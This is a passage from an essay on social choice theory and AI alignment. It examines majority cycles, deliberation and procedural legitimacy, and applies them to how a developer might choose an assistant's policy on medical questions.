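Some of Mackie's evidence concerns what groups do rather than what they prefer. In laboratory experiments, researchers assigned each participant an ideal policy and paid each participant more the closer the group's decision came to that policy. The groups usually settled near the middle of the range of possible policies instead of wandering across it, and Mackie took this to refute the theorems that predict instability.

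Ingham replies that Mackie confuses cycles in preferences with groups that keep changing their policies. The experimenters had chosen ideal policies that left no Condorcet winner because they wanted to see how people would behave without one. The groups reached stable decisions even though, whatever they chose, some majority would have preferred something else.

The distinction applies to AI developers. An assistant may follow the same medical policy for two years because nobody has reopened the question. An observer cannot tell from the policy's duration whether most participants would have preferred an alternative, and would need to know their preferences among the options.

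### Choices with too many options to list

Ingham also objects that surveys can detect cycles only among a short list of options. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledged that their results covered finite lists and did not address the theorems about options that vary along several dimensions.

He illustrates the problem with a group that must divide a budget among three categories. There are infinitely many possible budgets, so no survey can ask about every pair. Suppose everyone likes compromises. Then anyone who finds a 50–50 split between the first two categories at least as good as spending everything on the third will prefer the budget halfway between them, 25–25–50, to spending everything on the third. Because budgets vary along more than one dimension, such preferences almost never produce a Condorcet winner.

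An invented case shows what goes wrong. Three members divide a budget among health, education and transport. Each wants 60% for a favorite category and 20% for each of the others, and prefers whichever budget is closer to that ideal:

| Current budget (health, education, transport) | Budget that beats it | Members who prefer the change |
|---|---|---|
| 45%, 35%, 20% | 20%, 45%, 35% | Education and transport |
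| 20%, 45%, 35% | 35%, 20%, 45% | Health and transport |
| 35%, 20%, 45% | 45%, 35%, 20% | Health and education |

An equal split doesn't solve the problem, because the health and education members would both prefer 40% for health, 40% for education and 20% for the third category. A survey that offered only the equal split and three budgets that each gave everything to a different category wouldn't reveal this, because the equal split would win every comparison and look stable.

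AI behavior can resemble either case. The choice of whether an assistant should answer, warn or refuse has a short list of options, and surveys can test it. Writing a long set of principles is more like setting a budget, because it means deciding how far helpfulness should give way to caution, privacy or fairness, and each of these trade-offs can be set at many levels. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) also describes the space of possible responses as effectively unbounded, while people's feedback covers only a sparse set of comparisons.

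Mackie's answer to the problem of several dimensions is the "uncovered set", which contains every option that no other option covers. One option covers another if it beats that option and also beats everything that option beats. Under many procedures, voters who think ahead will choose from this set. If ideal policies cluster around a center in a bell-shaped pattern, the set shrinks as the number of voters grows, and with 435 voters it is practically a single point. The uncovered set also predicted 93% of the outcomes in the experiments. Mackie concludes that any cycles among large electorates should be trivial, because they involve only similar, centrist options.

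*Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) supports part of this answer. An infinitely large population with normally distributed preferences has no cycle, though small samples from it may have one. A cycle can also appear if the distribution is lopsided. Mackie himself notes that the uncovered set can be larger when two parties are polarized, and that it covers nearly the whole range of ideal points when people compete only for shares of a fixed sum.

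This answer partly counters Riker, whose agenda theorems allow majority voting to reach almost any outcome. If opinions about AI cluster around a center, the public's preferences may rule out extreme policies even though they do not single out one moderate policy. But if the developer offers only four extreme policies, participants cannot choose a moderate one, however many of them would prefer it.

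### Cycles in the preference data used to train AI

Developers often train language models on people's comparisons of responses. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a reward model to score each response, then trains the assistant to produce responses with high scores. Scores put the responses in a single order, so they cannot form a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, leaving ties aside, some set of scores can match the majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle.

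They also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. If at least three people rank *n* responses at random, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − *c*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sup>−*c*<sub>2</sub>*n*</sup>, where *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are positive constants. For example, three people can rank three responses in 216 ways, 12 of which produce a cycle, so the chance is 1 in 18. A set of 300 responses can be split into 100 separate groups of three, and the chance that none of them has a cycle is (17/18)<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.3%.

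Liu and colleagues extend the result beyond an impartial culture to the Luce model, in which responses have different weights and people tend to rank heavier ones higher. This answers part of Mackie's objection, since some responses can now be more popular than others. But in a Luce model with unequal weights, most of the population prefers the heavier response in every pair, so the population's majority preferences have no cycle. The cycles in the theorem arise because a fixed number of people rank a growing number of responses. The theorem therefore gives more reason to worry about cycles in the labels a developer collects than about cycles in what the public wants.

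Measured rates are much lower than certainty. In Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, professional designers compared images that four AI models had generated from the same prompt. Five designers judged each set on one of nine criteria, such as typography or color, with 80 prompts per criterion. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues drew samples of the same size from three older datasets, including one that researchers use to train and test AI models that score images:

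| Source of rankings (four options, five people) | Share of sets containing a majority cycle |
|---|---|
| Random rankings | 21% |
| Film ratings | 15% |
| Designers' rankings, depending on the criterion | 6% to 15% |
| Sushi preferences | 11% |
| HPSv2, a dataset of preferences among AI-generated images | 6% |

These figures support Mackie's view that real preferences cycle less than random ones, although the difference was statistically significant for only four of the nine design criteria. The figures probably overstate how often a whole population's preferences would cycle, because panels of five produce some cycles by chance. They also include cycles among lower-ranked images, even when one image beats all the others.

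Zhu and colleagues infer that the designers share a weak common ordering and do not belong to factions with opposed tastes. The cycle rates alone cannot establish this, because a low rate shows only that majority preferences are consistent. If 60% of a panel holds one ranking and 40% holds the reverse, majority preferences contain no cycles, but the panel is deeply divided and the minority loses every pairwise vote.

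These are also judgments about images, and questions about how an assistant should behave may involve sharper conflicts between values. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) shows how such conflicts could produce a cycle, using responses that each beat another on a different quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. But it constructed these cycles to test training methods and did not measure how often they occur. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) ranked language models on performance measures such as accuracy and running time, treated each ranking as a vote, and found a cycle in 51 of the 57 subject areas tested. It counted a subject area if any of 20 combinations of three measures produced a cycle, so a single vote would cycle less often. Still, the result suggests that cycles arise easily when criteria conflict.

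Even without cycles, a reward model's rankings can depend on which responses are offered. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and no constraint on the scores, the standard training method ranks responses by their Borda scores. Adding several near-copies of one response can then change how the others rank, as the curt refusal did in the earlier example.

### What rarity can establish

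Mackie's reply gives a developer good reason not to assume its result is unstable. If participants ranked a short list and one option beat every other in head-to-head majority votes, a rule that picks this Condorcet winner will give the same result after the developer removes any of the losing options. Many public-input exercises probably have such a winner. Adding an option could still change the result, because nobody has yet compared the new option with the winner, and on questions with several dimensions a majority would nearly always prefer some possible addition.

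Some changes of winner may also be harmless. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examined 107 prompts with three annotators each. For 79% of the prompts, at least two annotators found more than one response acceptable. If adding options replaces one widely acceptable response with another, few participants have much reason to complain. But the developer has to check each case, because many people may reject the new winner.

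A low average rate of cycles doesn't help with the cases where they occur. At a rate of 6%, a developer with 100,000 prompts would find majority cycles in about 6,000 of them. Ingham notes that replies like Mackie's do not challenge, and sometimes implicitly concede, Riker's claim that frequent cycles would undermine the idea of a popular will. The developer in the medical poll already knows that its participants' preferences form a cycle. The fact that most other polls have no cycle has no bearing on whether the developer may still adopt full answers in the public's name.

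## The deliberative view

The developer in the medical poll counted rankings that people had formed on their own. It could instead bring the participants together, let them question one another and a few doctors, and then ask them to rank the options again. On the deliberative view, a decision is legitimate when it results from a free and equal exchange of reasons. In *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, List (2017) writes that political theorists widely accept that democracy needs reasoned, well-informed discussion, not just voting.

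Deliberative democrats have answered Riker in two ways. Some say that discussion changes people's preferences so that cycles become less likely. Others say that good reasons can make a decision legitimate even if the cycle remains. Experiments can test the first claim, but they cannot settle the second.

### Why a single dimension prevents cycles

Suppose the developer orders the three responses from least to most cautious as F, W, R. A ranking is single-peaked on this line if the person has a favorite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. A single-peaked ranking with R first therefore has W second and F last. In the medical poll, the F and W groups fit this pattern, but the R group does not, because it puts W last although W lies between the other two.

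With three options, a ranking fits a line unless it puts the middle option last. In the medical poll, each option comes last for one of the groups, so about a third of participants' rankings will not fit, whichever option the developer puts in the middle.

If everyone's ranking fits the same line, there is always a Condorcet winner, an option that no other can beat in a head-to-head vote. This is the favorite of the middle person when the participants are lined up in the order of their favorites. Against any option to its left, it gets the votes of the middle person and everyone to her right, which is at least half. The same reasoning applies to options on its right. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) describe this option as an attractive compromise because it is the median choice on a scale that everyone shares.

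An earlier variant of the medical poll shows this. When the R group moved W from last place to second, every ranking fitted the line from F to R, and W became the Condorcet winner.

Single-peaked rankings also limit how far a new option can move the result. Suppose the developer adds a response that gives only general information, which falls between W and R, and everyone's ranking still fits the line. W still beats F and R, so the result could only stay at W or move to the new response next to it. This limit depends on a voting rule that picks the Condorcet winner, which plurality rule would not do here.

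### How discussion might help

David Miller, Jack Knight and James Johnson, and later John Dryzek and Christian List, proposed that people do not have to agree on what to do, as long as they agree on what the dispute is about. List calls this "meta-agreement". The most ambitious hope, which List and colleagues call naive, is that discussion will make everyone agree on what to do, so that there is no need to count votes.

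List and colleagues illustrate the process with energy policy. People talking about power plants may first notice that they disagree mostly about cost versus the environment. They then learn where the options fall on that scale. Coal is cheap and dirty, natural gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. Finally, each person picks a favorite and ranks the rest by their distance from it. An environmentalist will put wind first, gas second and coal last. Someone who cares about bills may reverse that order, but both rankings fit the same scale.

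In the medical poll, the obstacle is the R group's belief that warnings make a risky answer seem safer than it is. Participants could examine evidence about this, and either finding could remove the cycle. If the evidence showed that warnings work, the R group might move W up to second place, and W would win. If it showed that the R group was right, the W group might adopt the R group's ranking, and R would win with 66% of first choices.

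People's preferences can also fit a single scale without much thought. List and colleagues acknowledge that people may copy the rankings of politicians they identify with. If those politicians see the issue on one scale, their followers will appear to as well.

Riker himself wrote that a shared view of the political dimension would guarantee an orderly result, but he expected such a view only on "issues of minor importance".

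### Experiments with deliberative polls

Most of the evidence comes from Deliberative Polls, in which organizers interview a random sample of the public and invite its members to a weekend of discussion. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with trained moderators and put questions to competing experts. At the end they answer the interview questions again.

Researchers measure how closely the participants' rankings fit a single line by finding the largest share of people whose rankings all fit the same line. In the medical poll this share is 67%, almost the lowest possible with three options, because any line fits four of the six possible rankings. With four options, a line fits only 8 of the 24 rankings, so the share can fall to a third. These minimums assume that nobody ranks two options as equal.

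Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), tested whether the discussion itself makes the difference. In March 2002, 132 people from New Haven, Connecticut, and the surrounding towns discussed two local issues. One was whether to maintain, expand or end passenger flights at the regional airport. The other was whether towns should share the tax revenue from new businesses, with four options running from full local control to compulsory sharing. The researchers randomly assigned half of the small groups to start with the airport and half to start with revenue sharing. Participants ranked the options before the weekend, after the first session and at the end:

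| Issue and group | Before the weekend | After the first session | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing, groups that discussed it first | 47% | 78% | 76% |
| Revenue sharing, groups that discussed it second | 56% | 63% | 84% |
| Airport, groups that discussed it first | 80% | 81% | 86% |
| Airport, groups that discussed it second | 82% | 88% | 84% |

On revenue sharing, the proportion of people who fitted a single line rose sharply in each half of the sample while that half discussed the issue. Both halves had the same invitation and briefing materials, so the discussion probably caused most of the change. On the airport, discussion made little difference. Farrar and colleagues suggest that people had already thought about it, since the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on airport expansion in the previous year but had mentioned revenue sharing only seven times.

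List and colleagues found a similar pattern across 13 issues from nine Deliberative Polls, including the one in New Haven. The share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line rose by an average of 13 percentage points on the ten less prominent issues, but did not rise on average on the three most prominent. Where the researchers could measure factual knowledge, the share rose by 15 points among the participants who knew most at the end and by 5 points among the rest. This suggests that people were learning about the issue and not merely copying others. But they did not come to agree on what to do, and on nine of the 13 issues their first choices were more divided after the discussion than before.

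Few people have argued for years about how an AI assistant should answer a question about painkillers, so discussion might have a large effect on their views about questions like this. But discussion can change which option wins as well as the pattern of preferences. The Condorcet winner changed on eight of the 13 issues. In a poll for one Texas electric utility, the number of participants whose first choice was new wind or solar plants fell from 103 to 65, while the number whose first choice was energy conservation rose from 25 to 115.

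Before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, participants in a deliberative poll initially preferred a president elected by the people, but after discussion they preferred one appointed by parliament. The referendum offered only the appointed president or the Queen, and voters kept the Queen. A developer that adopts the winner of a deliberative poll can therefore say what a sample of the public preferred after discussion, but it cannot assume that people who did not take part want the same thing.

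### Groups that had no cycle to remove

Ingham accepts that discussion moved the New Haven participants' preferences closer to a single line. He objects that those preferences had a Condorcet winner on both issues before discussion, so the experiment did not test whether discussion can remove a cycle. He compares it to testing a treatment on people who do not have the disease. The objection applies to the larger study too, because List and colleagues report a Condorcet winner before discussion on all 13 issues.

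List and colleagues can reply that they were looking at whether discussion prevents cycles, rather than whether it resolves existing ones. They generated a million random sets of rankings and found that a Condorcet winner was more likely when more of the rankings fitted a single line. That is a reason to expect discussion to help, but the rankings were artificial. None of these polls shows a real group resolving a cycle through discussion, as the participants in the medical poll would have to do.

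Ingham also objects that a shared understanding of the dimensions of a conflict, which Knight and Johnson expect discussion to produce, helps only if people agree that there is just one dimension. In the earlier example, Ana, Ben and Chloe already agreed that the two dimensions that mattered were detail and warnings, but because there were two, the organizer could still lead them to a policy that all three liked less than the original one.

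Discussion might lead people to see a complicated issue on one scale, as they often do with left and right in politics. Ingham finds it mysterious why discussion should have this effect, though he says only evidence can settle whether it does. Some participants may also think the medical question is about safety, and others that it is about treating adults with respect. Putting everyone on a single scale would require one side to accept the other's description of the problem, which is a lot to ask of people who disagree about values.

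Discussion could even make matters worse. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated groups whose members revise their rankings after hearing from others. When members were strongly biased toward their own opinions, deliberation tended to create incoherent group preferences rather than remove them, whether or not the members reached a meta-agreement. These groups were simulated, but participants who are attached to their opinions are common. Mackie shares the deliberative democrats' aim of answering Riker, but he also doubts that deliberation reduces instability enough, and suggests that other mechanisms may work as well or better.

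If discussion removes instability, a developer whose result has failed a robustness check should bring the participants back, let them talk, collect new rankings and recompute the result with other menus. This seems most promising when there are few options, the public has not thought much about the issue and the options fall naturally on one scale. The developer should fix the number of rounds in advance. Otherwise it could keep reconvening people until they produced a convenient winner, which would be another form of agenda control. If the cycle remains after the discussion, this version of the deliberative view offers no further remedy.

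### Reasons as a source of legitimacy

The other version does not require the cycle to go away. In an influential 1989 account of this version, the philosopher Joshua Cohen describes an ideal discussion in which free and equal participants must support their proposals with reasons the others could accept. A decision is legitimate if such people could reach a free and reasoned agreement on it. In the medical poll, a participant could argue that warnings give users false confidence. She could not simply say that refusals suit her, since that gives nobody else a reason to want them.

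Cohen thought that even ideal discussion might not end in agreement. When it doesn't, people vote, and majority rule can again produce a cycle. His account explains how a decision could be legitimate without expressing a popular will that existed before the discussion. It is less helpful to a developer that has heard good reasons for all three responses and still has to pick one.

Legal scholars have applied a similar idea to officials. Staszewski's *Reason-Giving and Accountability* (2009) draws on deliberative theory for an alternative way to legitimize government authority. The political scientists John Patty and Elizabeth Maggie Penn formally worked out what a justification must contain when no option is clearly best.

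### Patty and Penn's theory

In *Social Choice and Legitimacy* (2014), Patty and Penn argue that both Riker and his critics misread the impossibility theorems. In their view, the theorems apply whenever people have to combine conflicting goals, whether or not anyone votes. Their example is two US Supreme Court cases about electoral districts drawn to favor one party. Justices and litigants proposed at least six standards for judging district maps, and the standards can conflict, since a map with compact districts may still favor a party. Patty and Penn see such conflicts as the reason government exists.

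When goals conflict in this way, adding them up may leave no best option. In the chapter *Legitimacy and Choice*, Patty and Penn conclude that a legitimate choice then needs an explanation beyond the details of how the goals were added up. They ask why citizens should respect and obey a decision that may not be the best one, so their theory is about authority as well as legitimacy.

Nou, in *The Possible Dream*, a review of the book, summarizes the requirements. Each step of the decision has to be consistent with a principle, later steps have to follow from earlier ones, and the decision-maker has to explain why it left some options out. For a principle that compares options two at a time, such as majority preference, they can be written as follows:

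1. The decision-maker lists one or more options in a sequence that ends with its final choice.
2. Each option in the sequence beats every option that comes before it, according to the principle.
3. For every option outside the sequence, some option in the sequence beats it.

The principle may contain a cycle. If the developer in the medical poll takes majority preference as its principle, it can justify any of the three responses:

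| Final choice | Sequence | Why the choice follows | Why the other option is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | W, then F | F beats W | R loses to W |
| W | R, then W | W beats R | F loses to R |
| R | F, then R | R beats F | W loses to F |

A sequence containing all three options would fail, because the last option would lose to one of the earlier ones. A sequence containing only the full-answer option would fail too, because full answers beat warnings but not refusals. To justify full answers, the developer also has to report that a majority preferred warnings to refusals.

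Patty and Penn show that some choice can always be justified, but not every choice can be. Suppose the developer adds the curt refusal from the earlier Borda example, and everyone ranks it directly below the polite refusal, R. The curt refusal beats F by 66 to 34, so a poll that offered only those two would make it look popular. But the developer cannot justify it under Patty and Penn's theory. R cannot come earlier in the sequence, because the curt refusal does not beat it. If the developer leaves R out, the sequence must contain something that beats R, and only W does. The curt refusal would then have to beat W, but it loses by 67 to 33.

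The same reasoning applies to any option that everyone likes less than some other available option. The better option beats everything the worse one beats, so the developer can never explain leaving it out. This stops the organizer in the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, because all three preferred the starting point to the final policy. The theory rules out one of the worst results of agenda control, even though it accepts that majorities can cycle.

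It also gives a definite answer when one option beats all the others. The developer cannot explain leaving that option out, and no other option can follow it in the sequence, so it is the only choice the developer can justify. In the version of the medical poll without a cycle, the developer would have to choose W. It could not defend F by majority preference, even though F wins the plurality vote.

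Where there is a cycle, some participants may find the explanation unconvincing. Suppose the developer chooses F and tells the R group that it left refusals out because they lost to answers with warnings. The R group can point out that the developer also rejected answers with warnings, and that refusals beat F. The developer can only reply that any other choice would have given another group an equally good complaint. That shows F was no worse than the alternatives, but not that the public preferred it.

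### Who chooses the principle

Everything in Patty and Penn's theory depends on the principle a decision-maker adopts, but the theory does not say what that principle should be. They acknowledge this in the chapter *Theory and Method*, where they compare their theory to the Nash equilibrium, a game theory concept that predicts what players will do given their preferences but does not tell them what to prefer.

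A developer that saw the results first could exploit this gap by picking whichever principle led to the response it already wanted. The principle that users should get as much information as possible justifies only F, while the principle that the assistant should say as little as possible about dangerous doses justifies only R. Both justifications would be consistent, and neither would need a public vote.

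Announcing the principle before the vote would prevent this. US courts place a related requirement on federal agencies. Nou explains that an agency has to defend its decision with the reasons it gave at the time, and that under "hard look" review it also has to explain why it did not adopt particular alternatives. She thinks this kind of review may be the best real example of Patty and Penn's theory, and criticizes them for not discussing it.

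Even a principle announced in advance needs some support. The developer could ask the public to choose one, but people's rankings of principles can form a cycle, just as their rankings of responses can. The Supreme Court cases show that even a few judges can find it hard to agree on a standard. Patty and Penn's theory therefore works best when people already accept the principle and disagree only about how to apply it. When they disagree about the principle itself, a consistent explanation shows them how the developer reasoned from it but gives them no reason to accept it.

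### Explaining a result that failed the check

If reasons make a decision legitimate, the result still stands after a failed robustness check, but the developer has more to explain. A developer that adopted F and then found that R would have won without W should publish its principle, the comparisons that led to F and its reason for rejecting R. It should also disclose that a majority preferred refusals to full answers. Hiding this would deny the R group the fact it most needs to challenge the decision.

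The developer must also explain why it left options off the menu. Suppose it polled people only on F and W, and F won. If its principle is majority preference, it cannot explain why it left out R until it asks people to compare R with each of the other two. The robustness check supplies those comparisons, so it is part of the justification.

Sometimes a developer's real reason for leaving out an option has nothing to do with public opinion. It may have excluded refusals because they drive customers away, or because a law requires the assistant to answer. The developer can say so, and the public can judge whether the reason is good. But it then has to describe the result as what participants preferred among the options it was willing to offer.

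Patty and Penn accept some limits on the options offered. According to Nou, they favor rules that keep amendments in the US House of Representatives on topic and rules in many states that limit each bill to one subject. Such rules make it easier to see how a decision follows from its principle. Similarly, a developer might reasonably keep a question about privacy out of a vote on medical answers, as long as it explains why.

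### Discussion without organized groups

Work on AI and democracy often combines deliberation with sortition, the random selection of citizens. A small group that resembles the population meets for a few days, discusses a question and makes recommendations. AI developers have funded research on this model, and some researchers hope that language models could help many more people take part. Critics argue that the approach has become too dominant and gives a misleading picture of how democracy works.

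Critics of the deliberative view mainly object that it leaves out power. People usually form their political views as members of families, churches, unions and parties, and they take part in politics because they want something. They accept defeats partly because they expect another chance to win. A randomly selected group breaks up after making its recommendations, so its members cannot bargain over several decisions or punish an organization that ignores them.

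The critics offer a different model, the process that shaped the algorithm for allocating donated kidneys to transplant patients in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but patients and donor families won a place in it. The groups had different ideas of fairness and took about a decade to agree on a formula. Not everyone was happy with the compromise, but most of those involved could accept it.

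This criticism applies to both versions of the deliberative view. A weekend of discussion may align the participants' rankings without affecting anyone outside the room. A published explanation is of limited use if nobody has the power to demand a better one. A standing association of patients could insist that a developer add an option to its next survey and repeat the demand the following year, but the 132 people in New Haven could do neither once the weekend was over.

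But organized groups speak for people who have the time and money to organize, and many people affected by an AI assistant belong to no group that follows its behavior. Random selection can reach some of them, and even the critics think citizen juries are useful in a supporting role. A developer could use a random sample to learn what people think after discussion, and give organized groups a continuing right to challenge the options offered and the reasons for them.

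## The view that a fair process is enough

On the deliberative view, a developer must either bring participants together or justify its choice to the people who lost. Proceduralism can require less, because it bases a decision's legitimacy on how people made it, not on what they decided. On this view, if the medical poll was fair, the developer may act on its result.

Much of the support for this view comes from an argument that legitimacy cannot depend on a popular will.

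### A clean election with a majority cycle

Ingham (2018), in *Why Arrow’s Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, imagines an election he calls "Cyclical majorities". Three candidates, A, B and C, run honest campaigns. Every eligible voter takes part, knows the candidates well, has discussed the choice seriously, holds decent and reasonable views, and votes sincerely. There is no fraud or background inequality that might taint the result. Officials use the Borda count, and B wins. But one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A.

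The original medical poll has the same structure. Under the Borda count, F would win with 101 points per 100 participants, ahead of W with 100 and R with 99, even though 66% of participants prefer R to F.

Ingham uses the case against the principle that an election result is legitimate only if it expresses the will of the people:

1. A result expresses the people's will only if the people consider it no worse than any other available result.
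2. The people consider one result worse than another if a majority does.
3. In this election, a majority considers each possible result worse than some other.
4. So no result could be legitimate, whichever candidate won and whatever rule the officials used.
5. But if a result is illegitimate, somebody must have acted wrongly or some institution must be at fault, and here everyone behaved well and the institutions were sound.
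6. So at least one result could be legitimate, and the principle is false.

The fifth step rests on an intuition, which someone could reject by saying that decent people sometimes have no legitimate option. That position is hard to accept because doing nothing is usually an option, and it would have to be illegitimate too. For example, an assistant asked about painkillers has to respond somehow, and refusing is one way of responding.

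Treating votes as judgments about the common good instead of preferences doesn't stop the result from depending on the options offered. Majorities can still judge A better for everyone than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

### Why the argument works even if cycles never occur

Mackie's evidence that cycles are rare does not affect this argument. Anyone who says that legitimacy requires the popular will must also say, for instance, that electing B would have been illegitimate if the people had preferred A to B. The principle therefore has to hold up even in situations that may never arise. Ingham compares his example to the trolley problem, an improbable story that philosophers use to test moral theories. He accepts that the frequency of cycles matters to a different worry, that they make policy unstable in practice.

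A defender of the popular will might reply that the example is too strange for anyone to trust their intuitions about it. That is true of some examples, such as the philosopher's story Ingham mentions about people born with two hundred arms and legs. But a cycle requires only familiar kinds of people in unusual numbers. If A is on the left, B in the center and C on the right, many voters have to rank B last for a cycle to occur. Researchers do find voters who rank the moderate last, but they don't make up a third of an electorate.

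Another reply is that the principle was never meant to cover cycles. Ingham considers this an ad hoc exception, since people need democracy precisely when they disagree. He adds that a large electorate will contain at least a few people with every possible ranking of a short list. Discussion could in principle change how many people hold each ranking, producing any pattern, including a cycle. It would be odd if a theory of legitimacy applied before the discussion but not after it.

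The example does not rule out a weaker principle, that when there is a Condorcet winner, no other result is legitimate. Under this principle, a win for F, the plurality winner, would be illegitimate in the version of the medical poll without a cycle. But the principle does not explain what makes a result legitimate when there is a cycle. If its defenders say that a fair process does, they have to explain why a fair process isn't enough when there is a Condorcet winner.

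### Other definitions of the popular will

The popular will may be something other than what majorities prefer. Arrow's theorem alone does not rule this out, because a collective ranking can violate transitivity and still have an unbeaten option at the top. Ingham therefore relies on related theorems. They show that a definition of the popular will must be a threshold rule if it counts everyone equally, treats all options alike, compares two options only by who strictly prefers which, and never ranks an option lower because more people come to favor it. Under a threshold rule, the people prefer one option to another whenever at least *q* of the *n* citizens do.

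Any threshold short of unanimity can produce a cycle if there are at least 1/(1 − *q*/*n*) options. For a threshold of three-quarters, that means four options, as in this invented example with four groups of equal size:

| Group | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | B, C, D, A |
| 3 | C, D, A, B |
| 4 | D, A, B, C |

Three of the four groups prefer A to B, three prefer B to C, three prefer C to D, and three prefer D to A, so every option loses to another by 75 to 25. Requiring unanimity would prevent such cycles, but it would rarely produce a decision, as with the earlier rule that gave every participant a veto.

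A populist can escape the example by defining the popular will with the Borda count, which always puts some option at the top. Ingham replies that whether the people prefer one option to another should depend on what citizens think of those two options. He says that calling anything else the popular will might be "false advertising". In the earlier example, the Borda definition would imply that the public came to prefer a polite refusal to an answer with warnings merely because the organizers had added a curt refusal as a third response.

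Ingham concedes that his argument does not cover definitions that use information beyond people's rankings, such as how strongly they feel. A developer could ask people for ratings, but it would then need a reason to think that one person's eight out of ten means the same as another's.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a result can be legitimate without expressing a popular will. A fair process may still not be enough to make the result legitimate. Patty and Penn, for example, also base legitimacy on how a decision is made, but they require a justification as well as a vote.

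### The coin-flip objection

In its pure form, proceduralism holds that a fair process is enough. The philosopher David Estlund, in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, calls this "Fair Proceduralism", though he doubts that anyone holds it without qualification. The view is attractive because people disagree about what is right, and it doesn't require anyone to defer to someone else's expertise. The losers can accept the result without changing their minds. Ingham finds a similar idea in the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that the will of the people in a democracy is what the popular assembly enacts, because outside the assembly the citizens are only a crowd with no will of its own.

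The R group complains that refusals would have won if W had not been on the list. A pure proceduralist can answer that the group is like a team that lost a knockout tournament but would have won with a different draw. The team has no claim to the trophy if the draw was fair.

Estlund objects that if fairness were all that mattered, people could settle political questions by flipping a coin. "Nothing could be fairer," he writes, yet a coin flip would give citizens little moral reason to obey the result. Anyone who rejects a coin flip for setting a tax rate or a medical policy must want something besides fairness. He also objects that pure proceduralism leaves no room for good reasons. Someone with a better argument has more influence over the result, and a theory that requires equal influence would have to count this as a defect.

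Adding a discussion before the vote does not solve the problem. Estlund imagines a "Post-Deliberative Coin Flip", in which people discuss the options and then choose at random among those that still have any support. Everyone gets a fair hearing, and unpopular options have the same chance as popular ones. If 90% of participants favored answers with warnings after the discussion, and a few favored each of the other two responses, the lottery would still give each response a one-in-three chance. A proceduralist might say that discussion matters because it helps people recognize better reasons. But this assumes that some reasons are better regardless of the procedure, so the defense no longer rests on fairness alone.

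Mackie suggests another explanation of what is wrong with the coin. A democratic voting rule should give everyone an equal vote and also choose something near the center of what people think, and a lottery does only the first. He does not think people value voting rules for finding the truth. If a small minority were right about a difficult question, he would not want the rule to overturn the majority.

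The coin-flip objection works well when opinion has a center. But in the original medical poll, the groups are almost equal and every response loses to another, so a lottery among the three seems much less absurd. The objection is therefore weakest when it is hardest to keep the result from depending on the options offered.

### Epistemic proceduralism

Estlund keeps fairness and adds a requirement about the quality of decisions. In his view, called epistemic proceduralism ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge), a legitimate procedure must be fair, better than a random choice at finding the right answer, and the best at this among fair procedures. All reasonable citizens must also be able to accept the grounds for thinking it is this good at finding the right answer.

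Individual decisions can still be wrong. Mackie compares the idea to criminal justice, where trials should treat suspects equally and be as accurate as possible. A jury's verdict can be binding even if it is mistaken.

The losers therefore do not have to conclude, as Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought they should, that they were wrong. Estlund imagines a deck of 1,000 cards, each with a moral claim, and a reader who knows that 999 of the claims are true. The reader draws the claim that physician-assisted suicide is sometimes permissible. The claim is almost certainly correct, but Estlund doubts that the card gives the reader good reason to adopt it as a moral judgment. Similarly, someone in the R group could believe that full answers are a mistake and still accept that the vote settled the matter.

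Estlund does not claim to have proved that real procedures are good enough. He gives examples of conditions that might help: every adult may take part, participants sincerely address a shared idea of justice, they judge arguments without regard to who makes them, and they bring varied experience of life. A survey whose participants never hear one another's arguments falls far short of these conditions.

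Even under good conditions, an alternative to voting is "Queen for a Day", in which a randomly chosen citizen makes each decision. Estlund knows of no strong moral argument for preferring ordinary voting, so he thinks the choice depends on which method gives better answers. The usual evidence for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question and the voters judge independently, a majority of 101 voters will be right about 98% of the time, compared with 60% for one randomly chosen voter.

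Estlund is cautious about the theorem, partly because it covers only two options. He points out that someone must have chosen those two from a much larger set, and that people would want to know how. Suppose a vote between two responses picks the better one 98% of the time, but the organizers include the best available response in only half of the pairs they offer. The process then finds the best response 49% of the time, and even participants who always chose correctly would find it only half the time.

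A cycle also casts doubt on whether the theorem's conditions hold. If there is a correct ranking of F, W and R, at least one of the three majorities in the medical poll must be wrong, because no ranking can put F above W, W above R and R above F. If 1,000 participants judged independently, and each was even slightly more likely than not to be right about every pair, a two-to-one majority for the wrong answer would practically never happen. So the conditions almost certainly fail for at least one pair, and the developer cannot tell from the votes which one.

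Epistemic proceduralism requires only that a procedure do well over many decisions, so it is compatible with some cases like this, but not with a procedure in which the list of options regularly determines the winner. That procedure would be only as good at finding right answers as the organizers are at writing lists. Mackie similarly argues, in discussing Riker, that if votes could lead to almost any outcome, even competent and public-spirited judgments would not produce accurate decisions. Estlund's view therefore depends on evidence that instability is limited, while Ingham's argument against the popular will does not.

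### Several majorities in control at once

Ingham also has a theory of what voters gain from democracy if there is no popular will. He set it out in *Social Choice and Popular Control* (2016) and developed it in the book *Rule by Multiple Majorities* (2018). In his view, several overlapping majorities can have control at the same time, even if every option loses to some other option.

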